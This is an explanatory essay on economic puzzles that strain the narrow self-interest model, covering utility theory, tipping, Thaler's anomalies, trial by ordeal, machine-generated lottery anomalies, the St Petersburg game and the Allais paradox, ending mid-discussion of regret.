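# Economic puzzles that strain the self-interested agent model, and the argument that utility needs interpretation

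## The self-interested agent, utility, and what a failed prediction can mean

Economists often predict behaviour by assuming that people pursue their own material gain. They expect customers to buy less when a shop raises its prices, and workers to leave for an employer who pays more. The strict form of this assumption, called narrow self-interest, is that a person cares only about their own money, goods and leisure. It predicts behaviour well in many markets. In other cases its prediction seems wrong, or it gives no clear prediction, and economists have collected and argued over these cases for decades. For example, when day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, parents came later. People refuse free money when the offer seems insulting. Citizens take the trouble to vote although one vote almost never changes the result.

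Some people read such cases as evidence of irrationality, some as evidence of generosity, and some as a sign that economic theory has no content. Which reading is right depends on the assumptions behind the failed prediction, and there are usually several.

### Economic man

The self-interested agent, also called "economic man" or *homo economicus*, goes back to the British philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill. In an essay on method, first published in 1836 and collected in *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy*, Mill wrote that political economists consider a person solely as someone who desires wealth and can judge how best to obtain it. He included two other motives, dislike of work and the desire for costly pleasures now, because they constantly hold back the pursuit of wealth. Mill added that no economist had ever been so absurd as to think real people are like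 this. He argued that when several causes act together, a scientist must work out the law of each one separately before combining them, as astronomers did with the forces that hold the planets in orbit. Early critics nonetheless accused Mill of inventing a money-hoarding monomaniac. Persky (1995) defends him in *The Ethology of Homo Economicus*, arguing that Mill's agent also wanted leisure, luxury and sexual relations.

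Mill never used the phrase. The American economist Francis Amasa Walker wrote of "the economic man" in a book review in 1874, and in 1878 the French economist Claudio Jannet used the Latin form to complain that no such person had ever existed. The Italian economist Maffeo Pantaleoni adopted the name approvingly in 1889. His correspondent Vilfredo Pareto then removed greed from the concept. By 1900 Pareto was arguing that economists can start from the fact that people choose, and need not ask why. On this view, an ascetic who prefers ten blows to a good dinner has a preference like any other.

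Philip Wicksteed, an English economist, made a different correction in 1910. He pointed out that supply and demand require only that traders ignore the interests of the person they are dealing with, not that they be selfish. He called this "non-tuism", roughly "not-you-ism". Martin (2026), in *Talking Tuism and Ruminating on Rules*, gives the example of a shopper who buys canned food for a food bank. The shopper's purpose is generous, but they still pay the 99 cents on the label rather than rounding up to a dollar for the seller's sake.

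Despite all this, narrow self-interest survived as a working assumption. Schlicht (2020), in *The Homo Economicus Under Experimental Attack*, sets out three defences of it. The first is that self-interest is the strongest motive in economic life and so a useful approximation. The second is that economic man is an ideal type, a pure case against which to measure real economies. The third, the "as-if" defence, is that competition weeds out unprofitable conduct, so the firms and habits that survive look self-interested whatever the people involved intended. Schlicht fairly objects to the first defence that knowing an assumption sometimes works is little help unless someone can say when it does.

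### Consistency, utility and selfishness

Arguments about economic man often conflate three claims: that people's preferences are consistent, that people maximise utility, and that people care only about their own gain. The first two are nearly the same claim, but the third is separate.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice*, a set of graduate lecture notes, defines consistency by two conditions. Preferences are complete if, for any two alternatives *x* and *y*, the person finds *x* at least as good as *y*, *y* at least as good as *x*, or both, in which case the person is indifferent. Preferences are transitive if, whenever the person finds *x* at least as good as *y* and *y* at least as good as *z*, they also find *x* at least as good as *z*.

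Take someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to water, and coffee to water. The lecture notes supply a recipe for turning this ordering into numbers: give each alternative a score equal to the number of alternatives it is at least as good as, counting itself. Coffee is at least as good as all three drinks, tea as two of them, and water only as itself, so

U(coffee) = 3, U(tea) = 2, U(water) = 1.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If a person prefers coffee to tea and tea to water, a utility function U could score the drinks 3, 2 and 1. A person who always takes the best drink on offer behaves exactly as if they were maximising U. If they were indifferent between tea and water, both would get the same score. Only the order of the scores matters, so 9, 4 and 1 would work just as well, as would 100, 2 and −5. Economists therefore call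 such a function ordinal. Scores of 3 for coffee and 1 for water don't mean that coffee gives this person three times the satisfaction.

Suppose the person prefers coffee to tea, tea to water, and water to coffee. The recipe gives every drink a score of 2, which would mean the person is indifferent among them, but they are not. No other recipe would work either, because U(coffee) would have to exceed U(tea), which would have to exceed U(water), which would have to exceed U(coffee). For a finite list of alternatives, a utility function exists if and only if preferences are complete and transitive. Infinite sets, such as all possible lotteries, need a further condition, usually continuity, which rules out sudden jumps in the ranking.

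This construction doesn't mention the person's own gain. If the options were "I keep $20", "a stranger gets $20" and "nobody gets it" instead of drinks, someone who ranked the stranger's gain first would still have a valid utility function, in which that outcome scores 3. The University of Wisconsin's *Lecture 7*, an introduction to consumer theory, explains that people have preferences and that the utility function is a convenient way to represent them. A model can also drop selfishness and keep maximisation. *Choice, Preferences and Utility* (Dean, 2015) notes that even many "behavioural" models start from a person who maximises some fixed preference relation.

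In *Rational != Self-interested*, the statistician Andrew Gelman distinguishes rationality, which concerns how well someone pursues a goal, from self-interest, which concerns what the goal is. All four combinations occur. Putting savings into index funds is rational and self-interested, while giving thousands of dollars to a carefully vetted charity is rational but not self-interested. A day trader who follows tips from dubious websites is self-interested but irrational, and a person who runs into a burning building to save a goldfish with two days to live is neither rational nor self-interested.

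Defining "selfish" as "doing what one prefers" erases the distinction, since the charity donor is then selfish too, and so is everybody else, always. Gelman objects that the word then no longer marks any difference between people. Schlicht calls this redefinition a misleading game with words, because a grateful person aims to do the benefactor good or to repay a debt, and wanting to do so changes neither aim.

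### From a utility function to a prediction

To predict what someone will do, an economist must specify, along with a utility function, the person's beliefs about what each action will lead to, the options open to them, and their constraints of money, time and rules. The prediction is that they will choose the available option that has the highest utility, given those beliefs.

Suppose the coffee drinker walks into a café and comes out with tea. Perhaps they like tea more than anyone thought. Perhaps they believed that the coffee was stale, the machine was broken, or they had only enough money for tea. They may have ordered the wrong drink by accident, or the observer may have misread the cup. The failed prediction shows that at least one assumption was wrong, but does not by itself show which.

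The analyst has to decide even what the options are. When coffee and tea are both on offer, there are properly four alternatives, according to MIT OpenCourseWare: coffee only, tea only, both, and neither. This illustrates the claim that utility needs interpretation. A utility function implies nothing about behaviour until someone decides what counts, in a real situation, as an option, an outcome, and an argument of the function (a quantity on which utility depends). Changing any of these decisions can make the same behaviour look consistent or inconsistent, selfish or generous.

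Martin accepts that rational choice theory makes no predictions until economists add auxiliary hypotheses, for instance that people value leisure. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether utility numbers also measure something in a person's mind.

A failed prediction has four broad explanations. The agent may care about something the economist left out, in which case the utility function needs to change. The economist may have misjudged the consequences the agent faced, in which case the incentive analysis needs correcting but the utility function can stay the same. The agent may have made a mistake. Or the report of the behaviour may be false, or the behaviour so fragile that it disappears under slightly different conditions.

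Mill had already made most of these points. He used the term "disturbing cause" for anything that makes a prediction inaccurate, and distinguished causes that work through the desire for wealth from those that come from some other motive. He thought economists could absorb the first kind into their own science, but someone who had studied only economics would fail with the second. He also warned that an economist who casts doubt on an awkward fact still has to explain how people came to believe it.

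### A tip in a restaurant the customer will never revisit

A traveller finishes a $50 meal in a city they will not visit again and leaves a $9 tip. The waiter has already done the work, and no law requires a tip. If the traveller's utility is just the money they have left, every dollar of tip lowers it, so the best tip is zero. The economists Uri Ben-Zion and Edi Karni showed formally in 1977 that self-interest can account for tips only from customers who come back. Yet Azar's *Why pay extra?* reports that most people tip whether or not they plan to return, and estimates that tips in American restaurants alone came to about $27 billion a year in the early 2000s.

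Before explaining why diners tip at restaurants they don't expect to revisit, we should check that they do. Azar cites a telephone survey by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, who asked how much most people would leave after a $10 meal. The average answer was $1.28 for a restaurant the diner visits often and $1.27 for one on a trip to a city the diner does not expect to see again. These answers are guesses about other people's behavior, and what people say about tipping can mislead. For example, people say they would tip much more for good service than for bad, but their actual tips differ only slightly. Receipts from out-of-town diners would be better evidence. If they showed tips near zero, only the survey answers would need explaining.

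If the tips are real, the economist may still be right about the traveller's aims but wrong about the consequences of not tipping. The traveller might come back after all, the waiter might make a scene, or the person across the table might be a client who dislikes meanness. If so, regulars should tip more than strangers, their tips should follow the quality of service more closely, and a diner with no one to impress should leave less. The evidence on regulars counts against this explanation. In one data set that Azar reports, the average tip was 17.84 percent of the bill, and a weekly customer tipped less than one percentage point more than someone who did not come regularly. Several studies also found that regulars' tips were no more sensitive to service than other people's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they tip to get good service next time. The economist Robert Frank has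 suggested a subtler incentive. He argues that people who tip even when it brings no direct benefit acquire habits of trustworthiness, and that others notice and prefer to deal with them. Azar doubts that skipping one tip changes anyone's character in a way that people who were not there could detect.

The tip might also be a mistake. The traveller might want only money but tip out of a habit formed at home, wrongly believe that the tip is compulsory, or overlook a service charge already on the bill. In that case, they would stop tipping once someone explained the situation, and wish they had known earlier. Such errors should also become rarer with experience, but tipping has not faded away.

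Schlicht gives another reason why tipping might fade, even among people who care about the norm. A diner who leaves slightly less than the customary amount saves the whole difference, while the unfairness of so small a shortfall is barely noticeable. Each diner therefore tips a little less than is customary. If people base their idea of a fair tip on what is usual, the norm falls, diners tip slightly below the new norm, and behaviour ends up close to what narrow self-interest predicts. Schlicht counts tipping among the customs that do not seem to erode in this way, and infers that some psychological force sustains such norms. American restaurant tips have in fact drifted upwards. An etiquette guide of 1997 reported that the figure for excellent service in elegant restaurants was moving from 15 percent towards 20. Tel Aviv University's *Why Do We Tip?* summarises a theoretical model in which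 tips rise because appreciative customers tip above the going rate and conformists follow them, though the model does not establish that this caused the American increase.

That leaves a change to the utility function. Suppose the customary tip is $9 and the traveller would suffer a discomfort worth *g* dollars from leaving nothing. The traveller then tips whenever *g* is more than 9. Azar thinks the discomfort has two main sources: social pressure, which depends on other people knowing, and a sense of fairness, which does not. To separate them, he proposes having diners go alone into a room, put their tip in an envelope, and drop it into a safe that the restaurant opens once a week. Whatever they still gave would measure fairness, and the reduction from ordinary tips would measure social pressure together with any hope of better service later.

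Uber passengers tip privately through an app, and Chandar, Gneezy and colleagues (2019), in *The Drivers of Social Preferences*, found that they tipped on more than 15 percent of trips. Nearly 60 percent of passengers never tipped, and only 1 percent always did. Those who did tip added $3.11 on average, about 26 percent of the fare, according to the University of Chicago's *Nearly two-thirds of Uber riders never tip, study finds*. So some people will pay a stranger extra even when nobody is watching. The low overall rate suggests that being watched matters a good deal in restaurants, but tipping was then new to the Uber app, and passengers may not have had a settled custom to follow.

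Azar (2020), in *The Economics of Tipping*, concludes that economic models should go beyond a selfish agent without feelings. The restaurant evidence seems to support this, but adding a term to the model is almost too easy a repair, since some value of *g* will fit any tip. Martin makes the same complaint about explanations that appeal to norms. Saying that Americans tip more than Europeans because they follow different rules may be true, but it only redescribes the tipping. The added term has to predict something besides the behaviour it was introduced to explain. Flight attendants provide a modest test, because they also serve strangers but there is no custom of tipping them, and passengers who leave them nothing do not feel that they have cheated anyone.

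## Collections of puzzles and what their compilers conclude

Economists who want a general lesson usually collect many cases like tipping, but they have drawn opposite conclusions from them. Richard Thaler, a founder of behavioural economics (which brings psychology into economic models), collected cases to show that the standard model fails. Steven Landsburg and Peter Leeson collected cases that look just as strange in order to show that the model works once the analyst understands what people stood to gain.

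### Thaler's anomalies, then and now

Thaler began a column called "Anomalies" in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 1987. In the first one, he wrote that economists believe stable preferences, rational choices and markets that eventually clear can explain most behaviour. He called a result anomalous if fitting it into that picture required implausible assumptions. Thirteen columns became a book in 1992. In *The Winner's Curse*, Thaler and Imas (2025) revised a selection of the columns and asked whether the claims in each still hold.

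In *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* (2025), a magazine excerpt from the book, Thaler and Imas distinguish anomalies from differences in taste. If one of them likes the coffee at Joe's and the other likes the coffee at Bob's, that is a difference in taste. An anomaly would be someone who prefers Joe's coffee but will pay more for a cup at Bob's.

The book takes its title from a discovery by engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, which bid against rivals for government drilling rights. The sites it won tended to hold less oil than its experts had predicted. Experts' estimates vary widely, and the company with the most optimistic estimate tends to bid the most, so winning is a sign of having guessed too high. A rational bidder lowers its bid to allow for this. To test whether people do this, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of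 coins and other objects, each jar worth $8, to MBA students at Boston University. The students' average guess at the value was $5.13, but over 48 auctions the average winning bid was $10.01.

Samuelson and Bazerman also set a problem about a takeover. Company T is worth between $0 and $100 a share, with every value equally likely. T knows its own value and will accept any offer at or above it. Company A doesn't know the value, but could make T worth 50 percent more. A's best offer is zero, though most people reason that T is worth $50 on average, and therefore $75 to A, so an offer between the two should make money. If A offers $60, T accepts only if it is worth $60 or less, which means $30 on average. That makes it worth $45 to A, which has paid $60. Whenever T accepts an offer *b* of up to $100, A gets something worth 1.5 × *b*/2 = 0.75*b* on average and so loses a quarter of what it paid.

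People who get this wrong want money as much as economic man does, and the experimenters have told them all the rules, so they have made a mistake. An economist could respond by keeping narrow self-interest and dropping the assumption that people calculate correctly. The book's chapters on cooperation and on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can veto the division, are evidence that people are not purely selfish. But much of the rest is evidence against rationality, so the collection as a whole does not prove that people are generous.

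Thaler and Imas particularly like cases in which the same asset sells at two prices, because no unusual taste could explain them. In March 2000 the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld computers, to the public. It planned to give its shareholders about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share some months later. Palm closed its first day at $95, so the Palm shares due to the owner of one 3Com share were worth about $145. A 3Com share closed at $82. Investors were thus valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with about $10 a share in cash, at minus $63 a share. Owen Lamont and Thaler reported in 2003 that traders who saw the error had difficulty borrowing Palm shares to bet against them. Incentives therefore explain why the gap lasted, but not why anyone paid $95 for a Palm share when buying 3Com shares was a cheaper way to get one.

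Surprising findings are often flukes, so Thaler and Imas re-ran the main experiments on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. For chapters based on market data, they repeated the analysis, when possible, with data from the years since the original study. *Behavioral Economics Anomalies*, Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave in October 2025, reports that effectively all the anomalies held. These include preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, and the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. Thaler and Imas were checking claims that one of them had defended for decades, but they put their instructions and data online for others to use.

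They also warn against reading too much into a successful replication. According to Chicago Booth's *How Scrutiny and Iteration Made Behavioral Economics Better*, an essay adapted from the book, the basic patterns return reliably, but their size can vary a great deal between settings. Loss aversion, where losses hurt more than equal gains please, might be strong in one market and weak in another, and according to Markus' Academy, economists don't yet understand why. A government planning a tax needs to know how large an effect will be among the people who pay it, which a replication on Prolific doesn't show.

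### Odd practices as sensible responses

Landsburg's *The Armchair Economist* (1993) opens by claiming that four words sum up most of economics: people respond to incentives. When a practice looks foolish, Landsburg asks what purpose it might serve. For example, he suggests that expensive popcorn lets a cinema charge some customers more than others. A cheap ticket attracts people who would not pay much for the outing, while keener customers buy popcorn and pay more in total. Landsburg rejects the usual explanation, that popcorn is expensive because the cinema has no competitors once the customer is inside. The cinema has no competitors for its toilets either, yet it doesn't charge for them, because customers who expect to pay more inside will pay less for a ticket.

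This explanation requires popcorn buyers to be, on the whole, the people who would pay more to see the film. Economists Ricard Gil and Wesley Hartmann tested this in 2009 with data from a Spanish cinema chain and found support for it. Landsburg's account is a good example of correcting the incentive analysis.

Leeson's *WTF?! An Economic Tour of the Weird* (2017) deals with stranger practices, including wife sales, the prosecution of vermin, and trial by ordeal. Until the early thirteenth century, European courts that could not otherwise settle a serious charge sometimes made the defendant carry a red-hot iron, because people believed that God would protect the innocent. A priest bandaged the hand and inspected it a few days later, and a festering wound meant guilt.

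Leeson argues that the ordeal worked because defendants believed God would protect the innocent. A guilty defendant expected to be burned and convicted, so he did better to confess or settle. An innocent defendant expected a miracle and accepted the ordeal. The priest could therefore infer that a defendant who accepted was innocent, and could let the iron cool or judge the burns leniently so that he passed. Leeson's best evidence is a register from Várad, in medieval Hungary, covering 1208 to 1235. Of 208 people who carried the iron, 130 passed. Red-hot iron should burn nearly everyone, so he concludes that priests manipulated the results.

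The acquittals are good evidence that something other than burns decided the verdicts, but weaker evidence that the ordeal separated the guilty from the innocent. If only innocent people went through with it and the priests knew this, nearly all should have passed, but more than a third failed. Leeson answers that priests had to convict some people to maintain belief in the ordeal. Perhaps they did, but with that addition the theory fits almost any pass rate, just as some amount of discomfort fits any tip. Priests who simply pitied defendants, or followed local opinion about them, could have produced a similar register. To tell these accounts apart, a historian would need to know whether the guilty declined the ordeal more often than the innocent, but nobody knows who was guilty.

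The responses of Leeson's defendants also make sense only given their false belief about hot iron. Like Thaler's bidders, they pursue ordinary aims but misjudge what will happen to them.

Economists can choose among many possible models when they explain a puzzle. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a forum essay about economists' models of advanced AI, argues that an economist with different intuitions could have found different mathematics leading to different conclusions, and that academic rewards for novelty can push economists towards counter-intuitive conclusions. The same worry applies to a book of clever explanations, because readers don't see the explanations that the author tried and dropped.

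*Freakonomics* (2005), by the economist Steven Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner, stretches the word "incentive" further. They distinguish economic, social and moral incentives, and find all three in the American campaign against smoking. The tax on each packet is an economic incentive, the ban on cigarettes in restaurants and bars is a social one, and the government's statement that terrorists raise money by selling black-market cigarettes is a moral one.

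The distinction helps someone who wants to change behaviour by suggesting several ways to do it, but it blurs the dispute between Thaler and Landsburg. If "incentive" means a material consequence, the traveller who leaves a $9 tip in a restaurant they will never revisit is a problem for narrow self-interest, and an economist who attributes the tip to guilt has changed the utility function. If guilt counts as a moral incentive, the tip fits Landsburg's claim that people respond to incentives. Both descriptions fit the tip, but neither predicts what the traveller will do when the customary tip rises to $12.

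### A forum collection and its critics

In *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2026) discusses five topics on which he thinks people apply economic reasoning too broadly: prediction markets, land value taxes, higher education, free trade and the future of advanced AI. He calls these people "econ-brained" and thinks they neglect autonomy, by which he roughly means the ability of a person or group to survive and pursue its plans even when others are hostile.

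A land value tax charges owners according to the value of their land, whatever they do with it. Many economists like it because nobody can avoid it by producing less land. Ngo considers a group that owns a building and runs it as a community hub. The hub earns little, so it pays little income tax. Under a land value tax it would owe as much as a shop on the same plot, and it might have to close. One commenter replied that the owners already bear this cost, because they give up what a shop would earn there, and the tax only makes the cost explicit. Ngo answered that giving up money differs from having it taken, since someone who offers you $1,000 to quit your job does you no harm if you refuse.

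Ngo also suspects that ordinary people dislike land and property taxes because they sense a threat to their autonomy. Another commenter thought self-interest explained the dislike better. Retirees often own valuable property but have little income, so replacing income tax with a land tax would cost them money, and they have a lot of political influence. This explanation resembles Landsburg's, and surveys could test it by comparing retired owners with working tenants. The hub case differs because Ngo objects more to economists' advice than to their predictions, since an economist could correctly predict that the hub would close and still be wrong to recommend the tax.

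Higher education is closer to the puzzles in Thaler's columns. Graduates earn considerably more than other people, although their courses seem to teach few skills they use at work. The economist Bryan Caplan explains this by arguing that a degree signals to employers that a graduate is intelligent, conscientious and conformist. Ngo objects that there are much cheaper ways to signal those traits, and argues that universities instead form an elite class with its own norms. A commenter defended the signalling account by arguing that employers need a signal that is hard to obtain and easy to verify, and that free online courses are neither.

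Some replies disputed the picture of economics. One commenter pointed out that the 2024 Nobel prize in economics rewarded work on institutions and long-run prosperity, and that introductory courses use deterrence as a standard example. The commenter suggested that the real problem was simplistic argument presented in economic jargon. Another questioned Ngo's remark that few mainstream economists had considered national autonomy when they judged President Trump's tariffs. Ngo then searched for economists by name and listed every article he looked at, to avoid cherry-picking. The three more mainstream articles did not discuss America's position as a geopolitical power, but the other two did, and he called the result "kinda ambiguous".

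Another exchange concerned what belongs in a utility function. Ngo had praised Wei Dai, a computer scientist, for declining on moral grounds to invest in the AI company Anthropic, even though he missed an enormous return. Ngo considered this the opposite of econ-brained. Dai replied that the decision had been quite econ-brained because it drew on signalling, reputation and a utility function that may include moral values, all of which he said are now part of mainstream economics. Ngo countered that turning down an investment signals disapproval only in a community that would punish people for investing, and that economic models tend to leave such communities out. They disagreed about whether a model that includes moral values is still the model Ngo was attacking.

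*Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* is another forum list like Ngo's. An economics professor agreed with it, complaining that fellow economists tend to assume AI will always be a tool in people's hands. Another reader said the post was uncharitable because a growing group of economists takes the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

### Generating anomalies by algorithm

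All these compilers relied on their own judgement to find cases. Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, used a computer to search for them. They applied this method to expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk. In this theory, a person values a lottery by multiplying the utility of each prize by its probability and adding up the results, then picks the lottery with the higher total.

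They define an anomaly in terms of a collection of examples, each consisting of a menu of two lotteries and the choice someone made from it. The collection is a logical anomaly if no utility function could produce all the choices in it, but every smaller part fits some utility function. The Allais paradox, a famous pair of lottery choices from 1953, meets this definition. So does the following pair, which the computer generated from simulated choices.

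| Menu | Option 0 | Option 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6.71 for certain | 13% chance of $5.72, 87% chance of $8.64 | Option 0 |
| B | 11% chance of $6.44, 89% chance of $6.71 | 34% chance of $5.72, 66% chance of $8.64 | Option 1 |

To see the conflict, we can set the utility of $5.72 to 0 and the utility of $8.64 to 1, since the scale is arbitrary. Option 1 on menu A is then worth 0.87, so a person who prefers option 0 must give $6.71 a utility above 0.87. On menu B, option 0 must then be worth more than 0.89 × 0.87, or about 0.77, while option 1 is worth only 0.66, so the person should choose option 0 again. Either choice in the table makes sense alone, but no utility function that rises with money allows both.

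The first of their two procedures is a contest between the theory and a "falsifier":

1. Train a neural network on real choices, so that it can predict how often people will pick each lottery on a new menu.
2. Generate some menus at random and record the network's predictions for them.
3. Find the utility function that comes closest to reproducing those predictions.
4. Adjust the prizes and probabilities slightly, in the direction that makes the best fit worse.
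5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then check whether any utility function that rises with money could produce the predicted choices. If none could, keep the menus.

In symbols, the computer looks for menus *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ that solve

max over menus of [ min over *f* of (1/*n*) Σ loss( *f*(*x*ᵢ), *f̂*(*x*ᵢ) ) ],

where *f̂* is the network's prediction and *f* ranges over the predictions that expected utility theory allows. Trying single menus before pairs ensures that the collections it finds are as small as possible.

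The second procedure, called example morphing, starts from one menu and changes it only in ways that should not affect the choice under expected utility theory. Among those changes, it picks the ones that most alter the network's prediction. If the predicted choice flips, the first and last menus together form an anomaly.

Mullainathan and Rambachan trained their network on Choices13K, a public dataset of more than a million lottery decisions by 14,711 online workers. The procedures produced 881 anomalies among lotteries with two prizes. In 753 of them, the network predicted that people would choose an inferior lottery, even though the alternative gave at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more. The other 128 were reversals across two menus, as in the table. Of these, 36 belonged to a family that includes effects economists already knew about, and 92 belonged to two families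 that, to the researchers' knowledge, nobody had noticed before.

To test these predictions, the economists presented 60 reversals, half of them with three-prize lotteries, to about 1,000 Prolific users who could win real money. Respondents made the inconsistent pair of choices 11.4 percent of the time in the family that includes the known effects and 7.2 percent of the time with three-prize lotteries. For comparison, a review of experiments with real payments found the Allais pattern in 16 percent of respondents' choices.

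Careless clicking could produce some of these results. Someone who prefers option 0 on both menus but picks the wrong lottery 8 percent of the time will choose option 0 and then option 1 on about 7 percent of pairs (0.92 × 0.08). Mullainathan and Rambachan estimate the error rates needed to explain their results, and the median rates range from 4.5 to 13.7 percent across the types of anomaly. Errors at the lower end are plausible in a survey of 30 similar questions. Some individual pairs would require error rates of nearly 20 percent, which makes them better candidates for real failures of the theory. Even these would not be evidence against narrow self-interest, because all the prizes go to the person choosing.

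### How cases enter a collection

One solid exception refutes a theory that claims to cover all behaviour, and a collection of puzzles can supply one. The claim that self-interest is usually a good approximation is harder to test with such a collection, because it leaves out ordinary behaviour. Thaler (1988) invited readers to suggest topics for the column, and presumably few suggested ordinary cases, such as shoppers buying less when prices rose.

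Thaler and Imas say they left out strange seasonal patterns in share prices, such as a tendency to rise on Fridays and fall on Mondays, because no one could explain them, and they preferred anomalies that illustrate how people make decisions. The choice of cases also affects the replication record, because findings chosen for being large should replicate more often than typical ones. In Chicago Booth's essay, one reason given for why the findings replicate so well is the size of the original effects. For instance, selling prices were about twice buying prices, where standard theory predicts little difference. When Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments from leading economics journals in 2016, 11 gave a significant result in the original direction. An experiment in *Expectations as Endowments* (Marzilli Ericson and Fuster, 2011) was among the failures. It tested whether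 people's expectations affect how much they value an object, a question close to Thaler's work on the endowment effect.

Landsburg and Leeson's books select in the opposite direction, since a practice that no incentive could explain would be unlikely to get a chapter. Using an algorithm doesn't remove the selection problem either. Mullainathan and Rambachan's procedures look for the places where expected utility theory does worst, and the number of anomalies they find depends partly on how many starting menus they try, so the figure of 881 is not an estimate of how often people violate the theory.

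Estimating that requires counting the ordinary cases too. In *Overvaluing simple bets*, Goodman and Puri (2025) did this for binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a price ends above a certain level and nothing otherwise. They looked for trades in which the buyer could have bought a strictly better product, a bull spread, for less. They found this in 15 percent of trades on the S&P share index, 19 percent on gold and 25 percent on silver, and those buyers lost an average of 34 percent of the contract price by passing up the better product. These rates apply to small investors who chose to trade binary options, and may be quite different among people buying groceries or choosing a pension.

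## Thought experiments that turn on how an outcome is described

The anomalies that Mullainathan and Rambachan's computer found all depend on describing a win of $6.71 as the same outcome whether the money was certain or came out of a lottery. Someone who values certainty for its own sake could reject that description, and then the two choices in the table would no longer conflict. Philosophers and economists have mostly argued about such descriptions using imagined cases, where they can stipulate exactly what the options are.

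### The St Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss *k*, the player wins $2^*k*, which is $2 for a head on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The chance that the first head comes on toss *k* is 1/2^*k*, so the expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Someone who cares only about expected money should pay any finite price to play, despite a three in four chance of winning $4 or less. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed an early version of the problem in a 1713 letter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits Gabriel Cramer with the first solution, in 1728. Cramer argued that sensible people value money for the use they can make of it, so a second ten million is worth little to someone who already has ten million. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel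 Bernoulli published a similar idea in 1738 in the journal of the St Petersburg academy, from which the game takes its name. He proposed that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility.

If we apply the logarithm to the prize alone, the expected utility of the game is

Σ (1/2^*k*) × ln(2^*k*) = ln 2 × Σ *k*/2^*k* = 2 ln 2 = ln 4.

Since ln 4 is also the utility of $4 for certain, this player values the game at $4. Cramer had suggested the square root as one possible utility function, which makes the game worth about $5.83. This was an early case of changing the utility function to rescue a prediction. The change was mild, because the player still cares only about their own money, but each extra dollar matters less than the one before.

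An economist could also correct the incentive analysis. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar, because no bank can cover every possible prize. Suppose the bank has $2^24, about $16.8 million, and hands over all of it whenever the player is owed more. The first 24 terms of the sum still contribute $1 each, and the remaining terms together contribute one more dollar, so the expected winnings are only $25. A player who wants money and knows the bank's limits would pay at most $25. But Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out that if the player gives even a tiny probability to the bank keeping its promise in full, the expected winnings are infinite again.

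In 1934, the mathematician Karl Menger exposed a weakness in Bernoulli's solution. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates it with prizes of 10 to the power 2^*k* dollars. The first four prizes are $100, $10,000, $100 million and $10,000 trillion. Their logarithms to base 10 are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the expected utility is once more 1 + 1 + 1 + …. The same problem arises for any utility function with no upper limit, because someone can always choose prizes whose utilities keep doubling. According to HET Website's *Bernoulli and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, Menger concluded that utility must be bounded.

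A bound also has the odd consequence that a person close enough to it would refuse even a small risk for any improvement, however large. That seems tolerable for money, but less obviously so for other prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of days spent in heaven, where there is no clear reason why each extra day should be worth less than the last.

### The Allais paradox

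Diminishing utility cannot resolve a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Suppose someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets. The prizes below come from *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, a philosophical study of theories of rational choice.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
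| G | nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| H | $500,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| I | nothing | $2,500,000 | nothing |

Offered F or G, many people take the certain half million. Offered H or I, many of the same people take I, since an 11 percent chance of winning feels much like a 10 percent chance and the prize is five times as large. Let *u*(0), *u*(0.5) and *u*(2.5) be the utilities of the three prizes, in millions of dollars. Preferring F to G means that

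*u*(0.5) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(2.5) + 0.89*u*(0.5),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0.5) from both sides leaves

0.11*u*(0.5) > 0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(2.5).

Preferring I to H means that

0.90*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(2.5) > 0.11*u*(0.5) + 0.89*u*(0),

and subtracting 0.89*u*(0) leaves

0.01*u*(0) + 0.10*u*(2.5) > 0.11*u*(0.5).

This reverses the previous inequality, so no utilities satisfy both. The table shows why. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in F as in G, and the same in H as in I. Without that column, F is identical to H, and G to I. Expected utility theory depends on ignoring such a column, a requirement that *Counterfactual Desirability* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2015) calls separability.

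When the American statistician Leonard Savage met Allais's problem in Paris in 1952, he made the pair of choices that his own axioms forbid. He then persuaded himself that he had made an error. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, by Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, examines his reasoning. On Savage's account, the agent made a mistake, and nothing is wrong with the utility function or the incentives.

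The rival account is based on regret. A person who picks G and draws ticket 1 wins nothing, having given up a certain half million. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a philosophy course text, recommends including the regret in the outcome by describing it as "nothing, and considerable frustration". A person who picks I and wins nothing probably expected to win nothing, and feels only a little frustration.

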